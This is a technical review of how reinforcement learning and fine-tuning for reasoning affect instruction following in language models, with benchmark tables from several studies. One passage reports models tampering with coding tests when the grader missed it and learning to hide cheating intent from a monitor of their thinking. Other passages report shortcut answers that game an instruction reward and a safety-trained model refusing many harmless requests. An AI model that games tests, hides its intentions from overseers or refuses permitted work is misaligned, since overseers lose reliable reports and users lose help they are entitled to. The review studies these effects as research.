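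They also introduced a method called POLPO, which ranks one response above another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. It would rank the fully correct pencil response above the other three, but leave the right answer with a stray comma and the wrong answer without one unranked. Training then makes the model's own probabilities more consistent with the known rankings. These are the results with thinking switched on:

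| Training | All constraints met | Right answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 25.0% | 6.2% |
| GRPO, every check | 41.9% | 27.1% | 22.6% |
| GRPO, share of checks | 70.5% | 38.8% | 30.7% |
| GDPO | 58.6% | 30.5% | 23.3% |
| POLPO | 78.1% | 40.2% | 33.8% |

Every recipe improved both skills. Before training, a quarter of the model's correct responses also met all the constraints. After GRPO with the share of checks passed as the reward, about four fifths did. This fits the prediction, but the experiment didn't include a model trained on maths alone, so it doesn't show that the constraint reward prevented a loss.

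GDPO did worse than ordinary GRPO on the share of checks, possibly because it magnifies the differences on checks that nearly every response passes. The 7.4-point gap in the last column is more than two standard errors, although that doesn't account for variation between training runs. POLPO's 3.1-point lead over the same version of GRPO could be due to chance. So separate normalisation isn't always an improvement, and including both goals seems to matter more than how they're combined.

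Other experiments point the same way:

- **Requested length.** *The Policy Cliff* discusses work by Aggarwal and Welleck, who asked a model to reason for a given number of tokens and subtracted 0.0003 from its reward for each token above or below that number. The model learned to stay close to the requested length and was more accurate than a model held to a hard token limit. The paper calls this penalty a tie-breaker, but a miss of 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, enough to outweigh a substantial difference in accuracy.
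- **Image generation.** *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that training an image model only to match its prompts lowered its score for what people prefer, and that training only for preference made it match prompts less well. Training on both rewards with GDPO raised both scores.

An added reward can also be incomplete. *The Policy Cliff* also describes OpenAI experiments in which versions of o3-mini learned to tamper with coding tests when the grader couldn't detect the tampering, but not when the grader penalised it. When researchers instead penalised models whose thinking traces revealed an intention to cheat, the models solved more tasks honestly but also learned to cheat without revealing that intention.

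Instructions vary too much for any reward to cover them all. Bai and colleagues trained LongCat-Flash with GRPO, rewarding it for meeting explicit constraints and written criteria. Its IFEval score rose from 86.1 to 89.5, but its scores on two tests of following business guidelines and procedures, which involve longer sets of rules, each fell by about 3 points. Conversely, rewards that check only constraints leave out the quality of the answer.

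### Why would an unrewarded behavior decline?

A reward that leaves out the instruction can't be enough on its own to weaken instruction following. Models often keep following instructions after training on such a reward, as in Huan and colleagues' maths RLVR and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stage.

The word-limit example also requires training prompts that contain an instruction the model could disobey. Most maths training sets, including the one used in the MathIF experiment, consist of problems without added constraints. On such problems there are no obedient and disobedient responses to compare, so any loss of obedience must carry over from something else the model learned.

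When obeying is free, a KL penalty should preserve it. The best possible policy under such a penalty is:

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential is the same for both, so their relative probability doesn't change. A model that obeyed in half of its responses, and was equally accurate either way, would still obey in half of them after training. *The Policy Cliff* notes that the penalty breaks ties in favor of the original model's habits, so the theory poorly explains why those habits would decline.

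Even if following the instruction makes a model less accurate, training need not make it much less obedient. Suppose a model obeys half the time, and is right in 60% of its obedient responses and 70% of its disobedient ones. Obedient responses then make up 46% of its correct responses. If training eliminated the wrong answers and changed nothing else, obedience would fall only from 50% to 46%. It would fall much further if the model couldn't learn to avoid the wrong answers and could raise its reward only by disobeying more often.

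The largest losses after reasoning training came from SFT, which doesn't use a reward at all.

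## How can optimisation improve one behaviour and erode another?

A model uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so an update that improves one behavior can damage another, even if the damage earns no reward. Forgetting is the best explanation for the large drops in instruction following after SFT. Training updates for different goals can also conflict, but few researchers have measured this for instruction following. RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT, but it can make some successful responses so rare that the model no longer produces them in later training, where they could be rewarded.

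### Why RL forgets less than SFT

Forgetting means that a model gets worse at something it could already do while it trains on something new. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use. They used either SFT or GRPO on the same prompts, and GRPO had no KL penalty. They measured forgetting with six tests of other abilities, including IFEval. They trained dozens of models with different settings, which let them compare the two methods at equal skill on the new task.

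Scores on the older tests hardly changed as GRPO improved the new skill. SFT lowered those scores substantially, and in maths even a small gain in the new skill came with a sharp drop on the older tests. This fits the results of Huan and colleagues, who found IFEval losses after SFT but not after RL, although the main results in *RL's Razor* don't separate IFEval from the other five tests.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's responses to the new task:

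Shift = average of KL(π_0(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)) over new-task prompts x

Here π_0 is the original model and π is the trained one. The KL divergence is zero if both models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained model makes the original's usual responses less likely. A developer can calculate it without testing any of the older skills.

For the language models, the shift explained much of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes a higher figure, 0.96, which comes from a simpler experiment with a small image classifier. The classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. It had also learned to recognise clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot.

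Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on an arbitrary set of correct labels caused more forgetting than RL. But when they calculated the correct labels closest to the model's existing behaviour, SFT on those caused less forgetting than RL. So the harm from SFT depends on how far its examples are from what the model already does, and isn't inherent to the method.

Suppose a model gets a maths problem right without commas 20% of the time, right with commas 20% of the time, and wrong otherwise. Of the models that are always right, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original, KL(π ‖ π_0), uses commas half the time. Its divergence is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. A model that has learned to imitate a teacher who is always right and always uses commas has a divergence of log(1/0.2), or about 1.61, and no longer answers without commas.

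Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1, RL converges to the model closest to the starting model that always succeeds. The proof assumes that if the model can represent two policies, it can also represent any blend of them, which isn't generally true of neural networks. The proof also measures closeness by KL(π ‖ π_0), while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_0 ‖ π). This second limitation matters less, because the two were almost equally good predictors in the image experiment (R² of 0.93 and 0.96).

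Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own responses and learns from wrong ones as well as right ones. Either difference could affect how much the model forgets. To separate them, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a version of RL that learned only from the model's own correct responses caused little forgetting. SFT and a method that learned from other sources' right and wrong responses caused more. Training on the model's own responses, rather than learning from wrong ones, therefore seems to protect older skills.

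This seems to contradict *Surgical Post-Training*, in which SFT on a model's own correct responses still caused noticeable forgetting. The results may differ because RL keeps collecting new responses as the model changes, while ordinary SFT trains on a fixed set.

### Do smaller or unrelated updates explain it?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, look for the cause in the weights instead. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths, science, logic and code. On average, SFT on one task raised that task's score by 4.0 points and lowered the others by 5.1. RL raised the trained task's score by 6.8 points and the others by 2.3.

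They also trained the model on all four tasks, one after another. After SFT, the scores were on average 23.1% lower than the original model's, mostly because the logic score fell from 31% to 9%. After RL, they were on average 24.9% higher than the original model's.

The RL updates were much smaller than the SFT updates. RL updates for different tasks were also almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.00001, while the SFT updates had similarities of 0.1 or more in absolute value. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is why RL on one task does so little harm to the others.

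Their mathematical explanation is that the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. If every sampled response would push the weights in some shared direction, the positive and negative advantages cancel that push, and only the differences between the responses contribute to the update. SFT has no such cancellation, so it also trains the model on whatever its examples have in common, such as their layout.

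The angles between the RL updates are weaker evidence. Two random directions in a space with a billion dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.00003, so the updates are about as unrelated as random directions would be. They still affected other tasks, and RL on maths, for example, raised the science score by 7.6 points.

Zhu and colleagues also point out that RL noticeably changes relatively few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this pattern came from rounding, because the number format they used for training was too coarse to record very small changes. When they switched to a more precise format, the RL updates were no longer confined to a few weights, though the model performed identically. The size of the weight changes also predicted forgetting much less accurately than the shift in responses did.

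Neither paper explains why a larger shift on the new task damages older skills. The language models in these comparisons were also small, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test instruction following.

### When updates for two goals conflict

A training step can also hurt another goal directly. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients for goals A and B. A small step of size η along g_A changes B by about:

Change in B ≈ η × (g_A · g_B)

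If the inner product g_A · g_B is negative, improving A makes B worse. Suppose g_A is (1, 0) and g_B is (−0.5, 1). Their inner product is −0.5, so a step of size 0.1 along g_A improves A by about 0.1 and lowers B by about 0.05.

Developers can avoid this with projection, the method that ORPG uses for conflicting rewards. Removing the part of g_A that opposes g_B gives:

New g_A = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)

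The table compares three possible steps, each with η = 0.1:

| Direction | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| g_A alone: (1, 0) | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| g_A after projection: (0.8, 0.4) | +0.08 | 0 |
| g_A + g_B: (0.5, 1) | +0.05 | +0.075 |

The last row shows that two goals with conflicting gradients can still improve together, unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. A negative inner product therefore shows that training for A alone would harm B at that moment, not that the goals are incompatible.

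With more goals, training more easily reaches a point where no small step improves all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted DPO for this problem. Their method adjusts the combined update to help the goal that would gain least, but limits the adjustment so that a goal the developer considers minor doesn't dominate the update. They report better trade-offs in summarisation and safety for models from three families.

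### How common are conflicting updates?

Gradients often conflict even when a model trains for a single goal. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUPO*, compared the gradients for different questions in the same GRPO batch. Of 563 pairs, 262 (46.5%) conflicted, meaning their inner product was negative. Random directions would conflict half the time, so some conflict between maths and instruction gradients would be weak evidence of a trade-off. The evidence would be stronger if those gradients conflicted consistently, and more often than gradients for two maths questions do.

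Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME problems. In the model's middle and deep feed-forward layers, the gradients for the reward and the KL penalty opposed each other throughout training. Some opposition is inevitable because the penalty is meant to pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour, so this result doesn't show that better reasoning requires the model to lose other skills.

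They also point out that full projection can remove a useful part of the update. Each gradient is estimated from a limited number of samples, so two gradients may appear to conflict only because of noise. Qiang and colleagues instead adjust how much of the conflicting part they remove according to how reliable the estimates are.

### Can projection protect other skills?

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses a small set of general examples to estimate which directions in the weights matter for general abilities, then removes those directions from each safety update. This improved the trade-off between safety and general ability in several models. The paper treats interference as a major cause of the alignment tax, but not the only one. Other causes include poor data, a badly specified objective and optimiser settings.

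In *SAVeR²*, published in November 2026, Sun, Liu and colleagues ran a larger test of projection. They used RL to improve the safety of reasoning models ranging from distilled models with 1.5 billion parameters to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. At each step, they calculated one gradient for safety and one for reasoning. If the two conflicted, they removed the part of the safety gradient that opposed reasoning.

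To avoid removing too much of the safety gradient, they selected the reasoning examples that conflicted with it least. But this leaves the problems that safety training would harm most without protection.

The paper compares the distilled 7-billion-parameter model with and without projection. The last column gives safety scores across both the thinking trace and the final answer.

| Model | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Safety score |
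|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.80 | 39.76 | 31.69 |
| Safety training without projection | 90.60 | 32.53 | 68.66 |
| Safety training with projection | 93.06 | 33.73 | 78.01 |

This comparison doesn't support Sun and colleagues' claim that their method effectively eliminates the loss of reasoning ability. The model with projection solved only two more of the 166 coding problems than the model without it, and ten fewer than the original model. The 2.5-point gain in maths could be due to chance.

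The mathematical guarantee is also limited. Projection ensures that an infinitely small safety step won't lower the reasoning reward, but real steps are larger, and the errors can add up. The researchers prove an upper limit on the total loss in reward, which depends on step size and how sharply the reward curves.

Projection also protects only the skills that developers include. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 4.67% of harmless requests across three tests. After safety training with projection to protect maths and code, the model was less willing to do what users asked, and refused 47.67%. Adding harmless requests to the training data, with a reward for answering them, reduced this to 22.33%. Sun and colleagues didn't test explicit constraints such as word limits. To protect those, a developer would need examples that contain them.

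### When later training has too few successes to reward

RL can raise a model's average score while making it harder to train further. Wei and colleagues studied this with Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained one version of each model with maths RLVR on 7,500 problems and another with instruction RLVR on prompts with up to five constraints, where a response earned the reward only if it met every constraint. They then continued training each version with the other reward.

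The researchers sampled 32 responses to each test prompt and calculated two scores. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single response, and best@32 is the share of prompts on which at least one of the 32 responses succeeds. The table shows how maths RLVR changed both scores on instruction-following tests, in percentage points.

| Model | Test | Change in pass@1 | Change in best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
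| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFEval | +6.5 | −9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | IFBench | +3.2 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFEval | +7.9 | −11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | IFBench | +1.6 | −3.7 |

Pass@1 and best@32 can move in opposite directions because training makes the model more consistent. Suppose a model follows one instruction 50% of the time and another 10%. After training, it always follows the first and never the second. Its pass@1 rises from 30% to 50%, while its best@32 falls from about 98% to 50%. Wei and colleagues saw this pattern in prompts with mixed results, which moved towards constant success or constant failure.

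A user who asks for one response benefits from the higher average. The lower best@32 matters for later training, because RL can reward only responses that the model produces. Success may still be possible despite the drop, since a model that follows an instruction 1% of the time has a 72% chance of failing in all 32 responses.

GRPO needs both successes and failures on the same prompt, because every advantage is zero when all the responses pass or all fail. If each of G responses succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of getting a mixed group is:

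P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If a model follows an instruction with probability p, the chance that eight responses include both successes and failures is about 99% when p is 50%, but only 8% when p is 1% or 99%. A model that rarely follows an instruction therefore learns very little from most attempts at it.

### Training on instructions first

Instruction RLVR damaged maths performance much more than maths RLVR damaged instruction following. After instruction RLVR, best@k on AIME fell for every number of samples tested, from 4 to 32. In a separate check on a fixed set of maths problems, the share that the model never solved rose from 20.3% to 64.1%. Maths RLVR from the same starting point lowered it to 11.7%.

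When Wei and colleagues then switched the instruction-trained model to maths RLVR, the share of problems with mixed results fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. This was partly good news, since the share that the model always solved rose from under 1% to 47.7%. But it still never solved 50.8% of the problems, and with almost no mixed groups left, this set offered little for further training to learn from.

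That is far worse than the 11.7% after maths training alone, but the comparison is uneven. The maths-only run lasted 220 steps, and the model might have improved after step 20. The training set was also much larger than this set of test problems, so it could still have contained useful prompts. Wei and colleagues say the result doesn't show a permanent loss of mathematical ability.

### Training on maths first

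When the researchers reversed the order and gave the maths-trained model instruction RLVR, it got better at following constraints but lost much of its maths performance.

They tried to prevent the decline in maths performance with a KL penalty at strengths of 0 (no penalty), 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. The weaker penalties only delayed the decline. The strongest preserved most of the maths score but gave the smallest gains in instruction following.

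### How the first word changes the rest

The damage to maths performance seems to start with the first few words of the response. After instruction RLVR, the models increasingly answered immediately instead of working through the problem. The most likely first token on AIME problems became "Answer", while after maths RLVR it was "Alright" or "To", as in "To solve this problem".

Wei and colleagues compared the probabilities that the trained and original models assigned to each token in responses written by the original model. On AIME problems, the average difference was 10 to 107 times as large at the first token as it was deep in the response. So once a response had started in the original model's style, the trained models mostly continued it much as the original model would have.

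Without changing any weights, the researchers then forced the instruction-trained models to start their responses either as the original model would or with a step-by-step phrase. Best@32 rose for both models on AIME and MATH-500, which is good evidence that much of their mathematical ability remained.

The reverse test was less consistent, suggesting that a direct opening can harm maths performance but doesn't always. Forcing the original Qwen3-8B-Base to answer immediately lowered its best@32, but doing the same to Qwen2.5-Math-7B had no effect or helped. When the researchers inserted the same token later in Qwen3-8B-Base's responses, the model usually returned to working step by step, though best@32 varied.

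One likely reason for the change is that the instruction reward gives no credit for showing the working. A judge model classed 73.5% of the final instruction-trained model's successful responses as superficial shortcuts, such as very brief text or a list of required keywords. These resemble the nearly empty answers that Yoon and colleagues found after instruction RLVR.

### Attempts to preserve maths

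If the opening matters, training the model to start with step-by-step reasoning might protect its maths performance. To test this, Wei and colleagues used SFT on 50 correct solutions that began with step-by-step phrases before starting instruction RLVR. With gentle SFT, only 3.3% of the model's AIME responses began with a direct answer after 70 steps of RLVR, but all of them did by step 100. Stronger SFT didn't protect the model for longer.

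They also tried on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. The student was the original Qwen3-8B-Base, and the teacher was the instruction-trained version from step 100. The student's average success rate on maths problems fell from 34.3% to 8.8%, while the share of shortcut responses to instructions rose from 4.5% to 18.8%.

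The student didn't simply copy the teacher's preferences. The researchers measured how much more each model favored particular responses than the original model did, and found a correlation of −0.59 between the student's changes and the teacher's. The student had come to favor mainly short responses.

Teachers from earlier in training did less harm. Of four earlier versions, only the step-20 teacher produced a student that improved at maths, by 0.93 points. The step-40 teacher's student had the highest IFEval pass rate, 81.4%, but didn't improve at maths. A developer who chose the teacher by instruction-following score alone could lose maths ability without noticing.

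### How often do responses get both right?

In Wei and colleagues' MathIF test, maths RLVR slightly raised the share of responses that were both correct and obedient. Wei and colleagues also tested a model trained with instruction RLVR, and they repeated the test on 290 prompts from ReasonIF, whose constraints apply to the reasoning. They trained these models for 720 steps each, separately from those in the main experiment. The last column multiplies the first two rates to give the share of responses that would be both correct and obedient if the two were unrelated.

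| Test and training | Right answer | Constraints met | Both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF, none | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| MathIF, maths RLVR | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| MathIF, instruction RLVR | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| ReasonIF, none | 46.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% | 11.2% |
| ReasonIF, maths RLVR | 52.2% | 23.5% | 12.6% | 12.3% |
| ReasonIF, instruction RLVR | 43.8% | 39.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

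Both kinds of training raised the share of responses that answered correctly and met the constraints, and instruction RLVR raised it more. Wei and colleagues emphasise that these gains were much smaller than the gains in the trained skill, but simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. If only a quarter of responses meet the constraints, raising the share of correct answers by 11 points adds only about 3 points to the share that do both, even when the two skills don't conflict.

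In the main experiment, maths performance had collapsed by step 100 of instruction RLVR, but the table shows no such collapse. After 720 steps, the model was slightly better at the MathIF problems than before training and only about 3 points worse at those in ReasonIF. These prompts contain constraints, unlike those in the main experiment, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that the collapse depends on the training run or the kind of prompt.

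More training runs would help settle this. Wei and colleagues ran each setting once, and sampling many responses from one trained model doesn't show how a second run would turn out. They describe their models as two families, but both come from the Qwen series, and neither had been through ordinary chat training.

### Why maths training raised some scores and lowered others

The rise in pass@1 after maths RLVR seems to contradict Fu and colleagues, who reported that maths training lowered instruction following. The difference between pass@1 and best@32 can't explain this apparent conflict because, like pass@1, their metric measured average success, not the best of many attempts.

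The choice of test explains more. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which appears in both studies, had a higher pass@1 on IFEval after training, while its MathIF score fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Qwen3-8B-Base also had a higher pass@1 on IFEval, but its MathIF score barely changed. So maths RLVR seems to help these models follow constraints on general requests more than on maths problems. They were base models, so the training may simply have taught them to give a clear answer and stop.

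The split between instructions the model always follows and those it never follows could also contribute. If a test contains many instructions that the model already follows fairly often, making it more consistent should raise the average. If most are instructions it rarely follows, the same change could lower the average. This would fit the smaller gains on the harder IFBench. Best@32 results for MathIF would help to test the idea, but Wei and colleagues didn't report them.

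## Can developers train for both without losing either?

Judging by standard benchmarks, developers can mostly train for both reasoning and instruction following without losing either. Several recent training recipes produce models that are better at both than they were after SFT. But one of these recipes caused a large loss partway through and reversed it later, and Qwen3's developers accepted a loss on some hard reasoning tests. It's also hard to tell which part of a recipe prevents losses, because developers usually change many parts at once.

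### Training one goal at a time

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for every stage of a full training recipe from Nvidia. The recipe starts with Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base and applies SFT, then five stages of RL: RLHF, instruction RLVR, maths, competitive programming, and fixing bugs in real software. Each RL stage had its own prompts and reward, and all five used GRPO without a KL penalty.

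The table follows an 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with thinking on or off. The IFEval scores are with thinking off and the others with thinking on. In ArenaHard, a judge model compares this model's responses to demanding user requests with those of a baseline model.

| After | IFEval | IFBench | ArenaHard | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.8 | 21.2 | 70.0 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
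| RLHF | 50.1 | 24.5 | 90.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Instruction RLVR | 90.4 | 40.5 | 88.0 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Maths | 92.1 | 40.4 | 87.0 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Programming | 90.7 | 38.1 | 87.8 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| Software repair | 90.2 | 40.8 | 87.9 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

Every score was much higher at the end of training than after SFT. The finished model also beat Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's own model from the same pretrained base, which scored 85.0 on IFEval and 67.3 on AIME 2025. Qwen3-8B therefore did not have the best achievable combination of scores on these two tests. However, the new model was worse at using tools, scoring 64.4 on the BFCL benchmark to Qwen3-8B's 68.1.

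The maths stage is further evidence that maths RLVR doesn't have to weaken instruction following. IFEval scores rose by 1 to 3 points in all three models that Wang and colleagues trained, while IFBench scores changed by between −2.3 and +0.6 points. These models had already learned to follow instructions well, unlike the base models that Fu and colleagues tested.

RLHF lowered IFEval scores far more, by about 21 points in both 8-billion-parameter models and by 14 points in the larger one, while raising ArenaHard scores by 16 to 20 points. A developer who had stopped there and checked only ArenaHard would have seen a large improvement and missed the drop in instruction following.

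Wang and colleagues mainly blame the similarity between the RLHF prompts and those in IFEval. They add that the reward model favored qualities that people like in a response, which can conflict with strict constraints. IFBench scores didn't fall, perhaps because the models had failed more than three quarters of its prompts to begin with, which left little room for a drop.

### Why the later stages did little harm

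Wang and colleagues offer several reasons why a sequence of RL stages should resist forgetting:

- **The model writes its own training responses.** Its old habits keep appearing in the samples as long as they are useful, whereas in SFT the earlier examples disappear unless the developer includes them again.
- **The reward doesn't prescribe exact words.** Older skills that still earn reward should therefore survive.
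- **The rewards overlap.** Less rambling and fewer errors help in most tasks. The researchers expect forgetting when two rewards conflict sharply on similar prompts.
- **The prompts differ.** The team removed maths and competitive programming from the RLHF prompts, and moved from general skills to specialised ones so that general habits wouldn't overwrite the specialised skills.

The RLHF result fits the exception in the third point. The second point doesn't explain why instruction following survived the maths stage, where the reward depended only on the final answer and the language the working was written in. A better explanation is Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL keeps a model close to its starting point.

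The team tested a few of its training choices. Leaving maths prompts in RLHF lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%, while skipping instruction RLVR before the maths stage made little difference. Putting instruction RLVR before RLHF produced "much worse results", but the paper doesn't report how much worse.

### Keeping the answers useful

In early experiments, RLVR for instruction following made the models' answers worse on tests of human preference when a program check was the only source of reward. Wang and colleagues found two ways to limit this.

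For the model that can run with thinking on or off, the developers ran reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on instruction following only with thinking off. They suspect that a model is less likely to exploit the checker in this mode. The training carried over to thinking mode, where the model scored 85.3 on IFEval.

For the models that always think, they combined the program check with the reward model from RLHF:

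Reward = 1 + σ(q), if the response meets every constraint

Reward = 0, otherwise

Here q is the reward model's score, measured in standard deviations above the group's mean, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A response that meets the constraints gets a reward of 1.5 if its quality is average and 1.73 if it is one standard deviation better. A response that breaks a constraint gets 0, however well written it is. If all eight responses in a group meet the constraints, the advantages depend only on quality, so a one-word answer would lose to a proper explanation if the reward model scores the explanation higher. CALIF has the same aim but doesn't use a reward model.

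ArenaHard scores still fell by 2 to 4 points during this stage. The test consists of ordinary requests, so it would probably miss answers that lose substance only when the user adds a constraint.

Maths performance held up well, with AIME 2025 scores changing by +0.2, −2.8 and +0.5 points in the three models. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, saw a collapse when they applied instruction RLVR to base models. One possible reason for the difference is that SFT on long worked solutions had established step-by-step reasoning more firmly. Wei and colleagues tried something similar with only 50 examples, but it only delayed the change.

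### Reversing the order

Three months later, Nvidia moved instruction RLVR to immediately after SFT. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. After instruction RLVR, the model went through a mixed stage for science questions, tool use and structured output, then on-policy distillation, then RLHF, and finally stages for long documents, programming and software repair.

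They had found that strict instruction training made responses less appealing to people, while their new form of RLHF barely affected instruction following. So it made sense to train for constraints as hard as possible first, then restore the quality of the answers. They dropped the reward model from instruction RLVR for the same reason.

This is the order that had worked much worse in the first recipe. Yang and colleagues say the best order depends on the model and its training, and point to better SFT data and more complex RL tasks. But RLHF itself had also changed a great deal:

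| | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Scores each response separately | Reasons about pairs of responses and compares them |
| KL penalty | None | 0.03 |
| Length of RLHF | About 800 steps | About 30 steps |
| Thinking during RLHF | On and off in the model with both modes | Always on |
| Effect on instruction following | IFEval fell by 14 to 21 points | Negligible, according to the team |

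A 30-step run with a penalty for drifting has much less opportunity to do damage than an 800-step run without one. The thinking mode used during RLHF also matters. When Yang and colleagues tried RLHF with thinking both on and off, instruction following fell so far that the model couldn't fully regain what it had learned earlier. The new order may therefore have succeeded as much because the RLHF was gentler as because of the order itself.

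### Distillation from the best earlier versions

Yang and colleagues report that, even with the new recipe, some RLVR stages shortened the model's reasoning and could weaken its maths, and that RLHF could partly trade off against instruction following. To repair these losses, they used versions of the model from different points in training as teachers.

The maths teacher was the version from just after SFT, which was already strong at maths. Another teacher had gone through RLHF, and a third had gone through instruction RLVR and the mixed stage. For each prompt, the teacher for that kind of task rated every token of the student's response:

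Advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose a user bans commas. At some point in the response, the student gives a comma a 20% probability and the instruction teacher gives it 1%. If the student writes the comma, that token gets an advantage of log(0.01/0.20), or about −3.0, and training makes a comma less likely there. GRPO would give every token in the response the same advantage, including the tokens that were fine.

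The distillation took 52 steps. On the hard prompts in ArenaHard v2, it raised the student's score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of RLHF from the same starting point raised it to 80.7. On creative writing, both methods scored about 71. The comparison makes distillation look more efficient than it is, because the 52 steps don't include the RLHF needed to produce the teacher.

On-policy distillation damaged the student's maths ability in Wei and colleagues' experiment, where the only teacher had already lost much of its own. The Nvidia recipe instead used a teacher that was good at maths for the maths prompts.

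The final model did very well at both. It scored 92.4 on AIME 2025 and 82.9 on IFBench, almost the same as the 83.1 it had reached on IFBench right after instruction RLVR. With a system that let it check and revise many attempts, it also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. However, the published scores don't show how large the losses were before distillation or how much distillation recovered.

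### Instructions that last a whole conversation

The model did much worse on Multi-Challenge, a set of 273 multi-turn conversations. Some test whether a model keeps following an earlier instruction. Others test whether it remembers details, edits the right version of a text, or avoids contradicting itself. The table compares the model with three others. AA-LCR tests reasoning across long documents.

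| Model | IFBench | Multi-Challenge | AA-LCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 82.9 | 45.3 | 39.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 71.5 | 38.5 | 35.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 72.6 | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 70.2 | 60.0 | 58.5 |

Nemotron-Cascade 2 leads Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by 13 points on IFBench, which tests constraints that a program can check in one response. It trails by 15 points on Multi-Challenge, which tests keeping track of what a user wants over a conversation. Both gaps are too large to be chance. So a model can become excellent at the first skill and remain mediocre at the second, which may matter more in a chat product.

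The gap doesn't show that instruction RLVR made the model worse at conversations, because Nemotron-3-Nano comes from the same pretrained model and scored even lower. The two models that did well on Multi-Challenge were also far better with long documents, so some of the gap probably comes from how well each model uses a long context in general. Scores for the separate parts of Multi-Challenge would help show whether forgotten instructions were the main problem.

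### Merging specialists

DeepSeek took distillation further. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained a separate specialist for each area, including one for instruction following, with SFT and then GRPO. It then trained a single student to match more than ten of these specialists on the student's own responses:

Loss = Σ w_i × KL(π_student ‖ π_i), summed over every specialist i

The weight w_i reflects how important each specialist is, and the student learns mainly from the specialist that suits the prompt. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, not just the token the student wrote, because this makes training more stable.

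This stage replaced one in which DeepSeek used RL to train for several goals at once. According to the report, merging specialists this way avoids the losses that mixed RL often causes. A direct test would combine the same skills by both methods and compare the scores, including instruction-following scores.

Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models offer indirect evidence that on-policy distillation is kinder to instruction following than plain imitation. They learned first by imitating teachers' responses and then by on-policy distillation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) allows a comparison with a model that DeepSeek-R1 taught by imitation alone:

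| Model | Role | IFEval | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Teacher | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Student | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Teacher | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Student | 85.4 | 79.3 |

DeepSeek-R1's student scored 11 points below its teacher on IFEval, while Qwen3-14B matched one of its teachers, Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B followed instructions about equally well, so a weaker teacher can't explain the difference. But the students also started from different pretrained models and learned from different data, and Qwen3-14B had a second, larger teacher.

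### A loss the developers accepted

Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages. It started with a short round of SFT on worked solutions, then used RL on 3,995 problems in areas such as maths and code. Next, it used more SFT to teach the models to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The last stage was RL on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions about content, format and length.

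In the third stage, the developers took the examples with thinking from the model that had just finished reasoning RL, so that SFT wouldn't pull its reasoning towards another model's style. The examples without thinking covered a wide range of tasks, including instruction following.

Even so, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that the general training improved instruction following but lowered scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a loss the developers accepted. The largest model seems to have avoided this loss in maths, since it scored 85.1 on AIME 2024 after reasoning RL and 85.7 in the final evaluation.

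Accepting the loss can be reasonable, because most users ask for emails and summaries far more often than for competition maths. But Wang and colleagues note that Alibaba later gave up this compromise and went back to separate models for thinking and for instant answers, and that the new thinking models were significantly better at reasoning than the combined ones.

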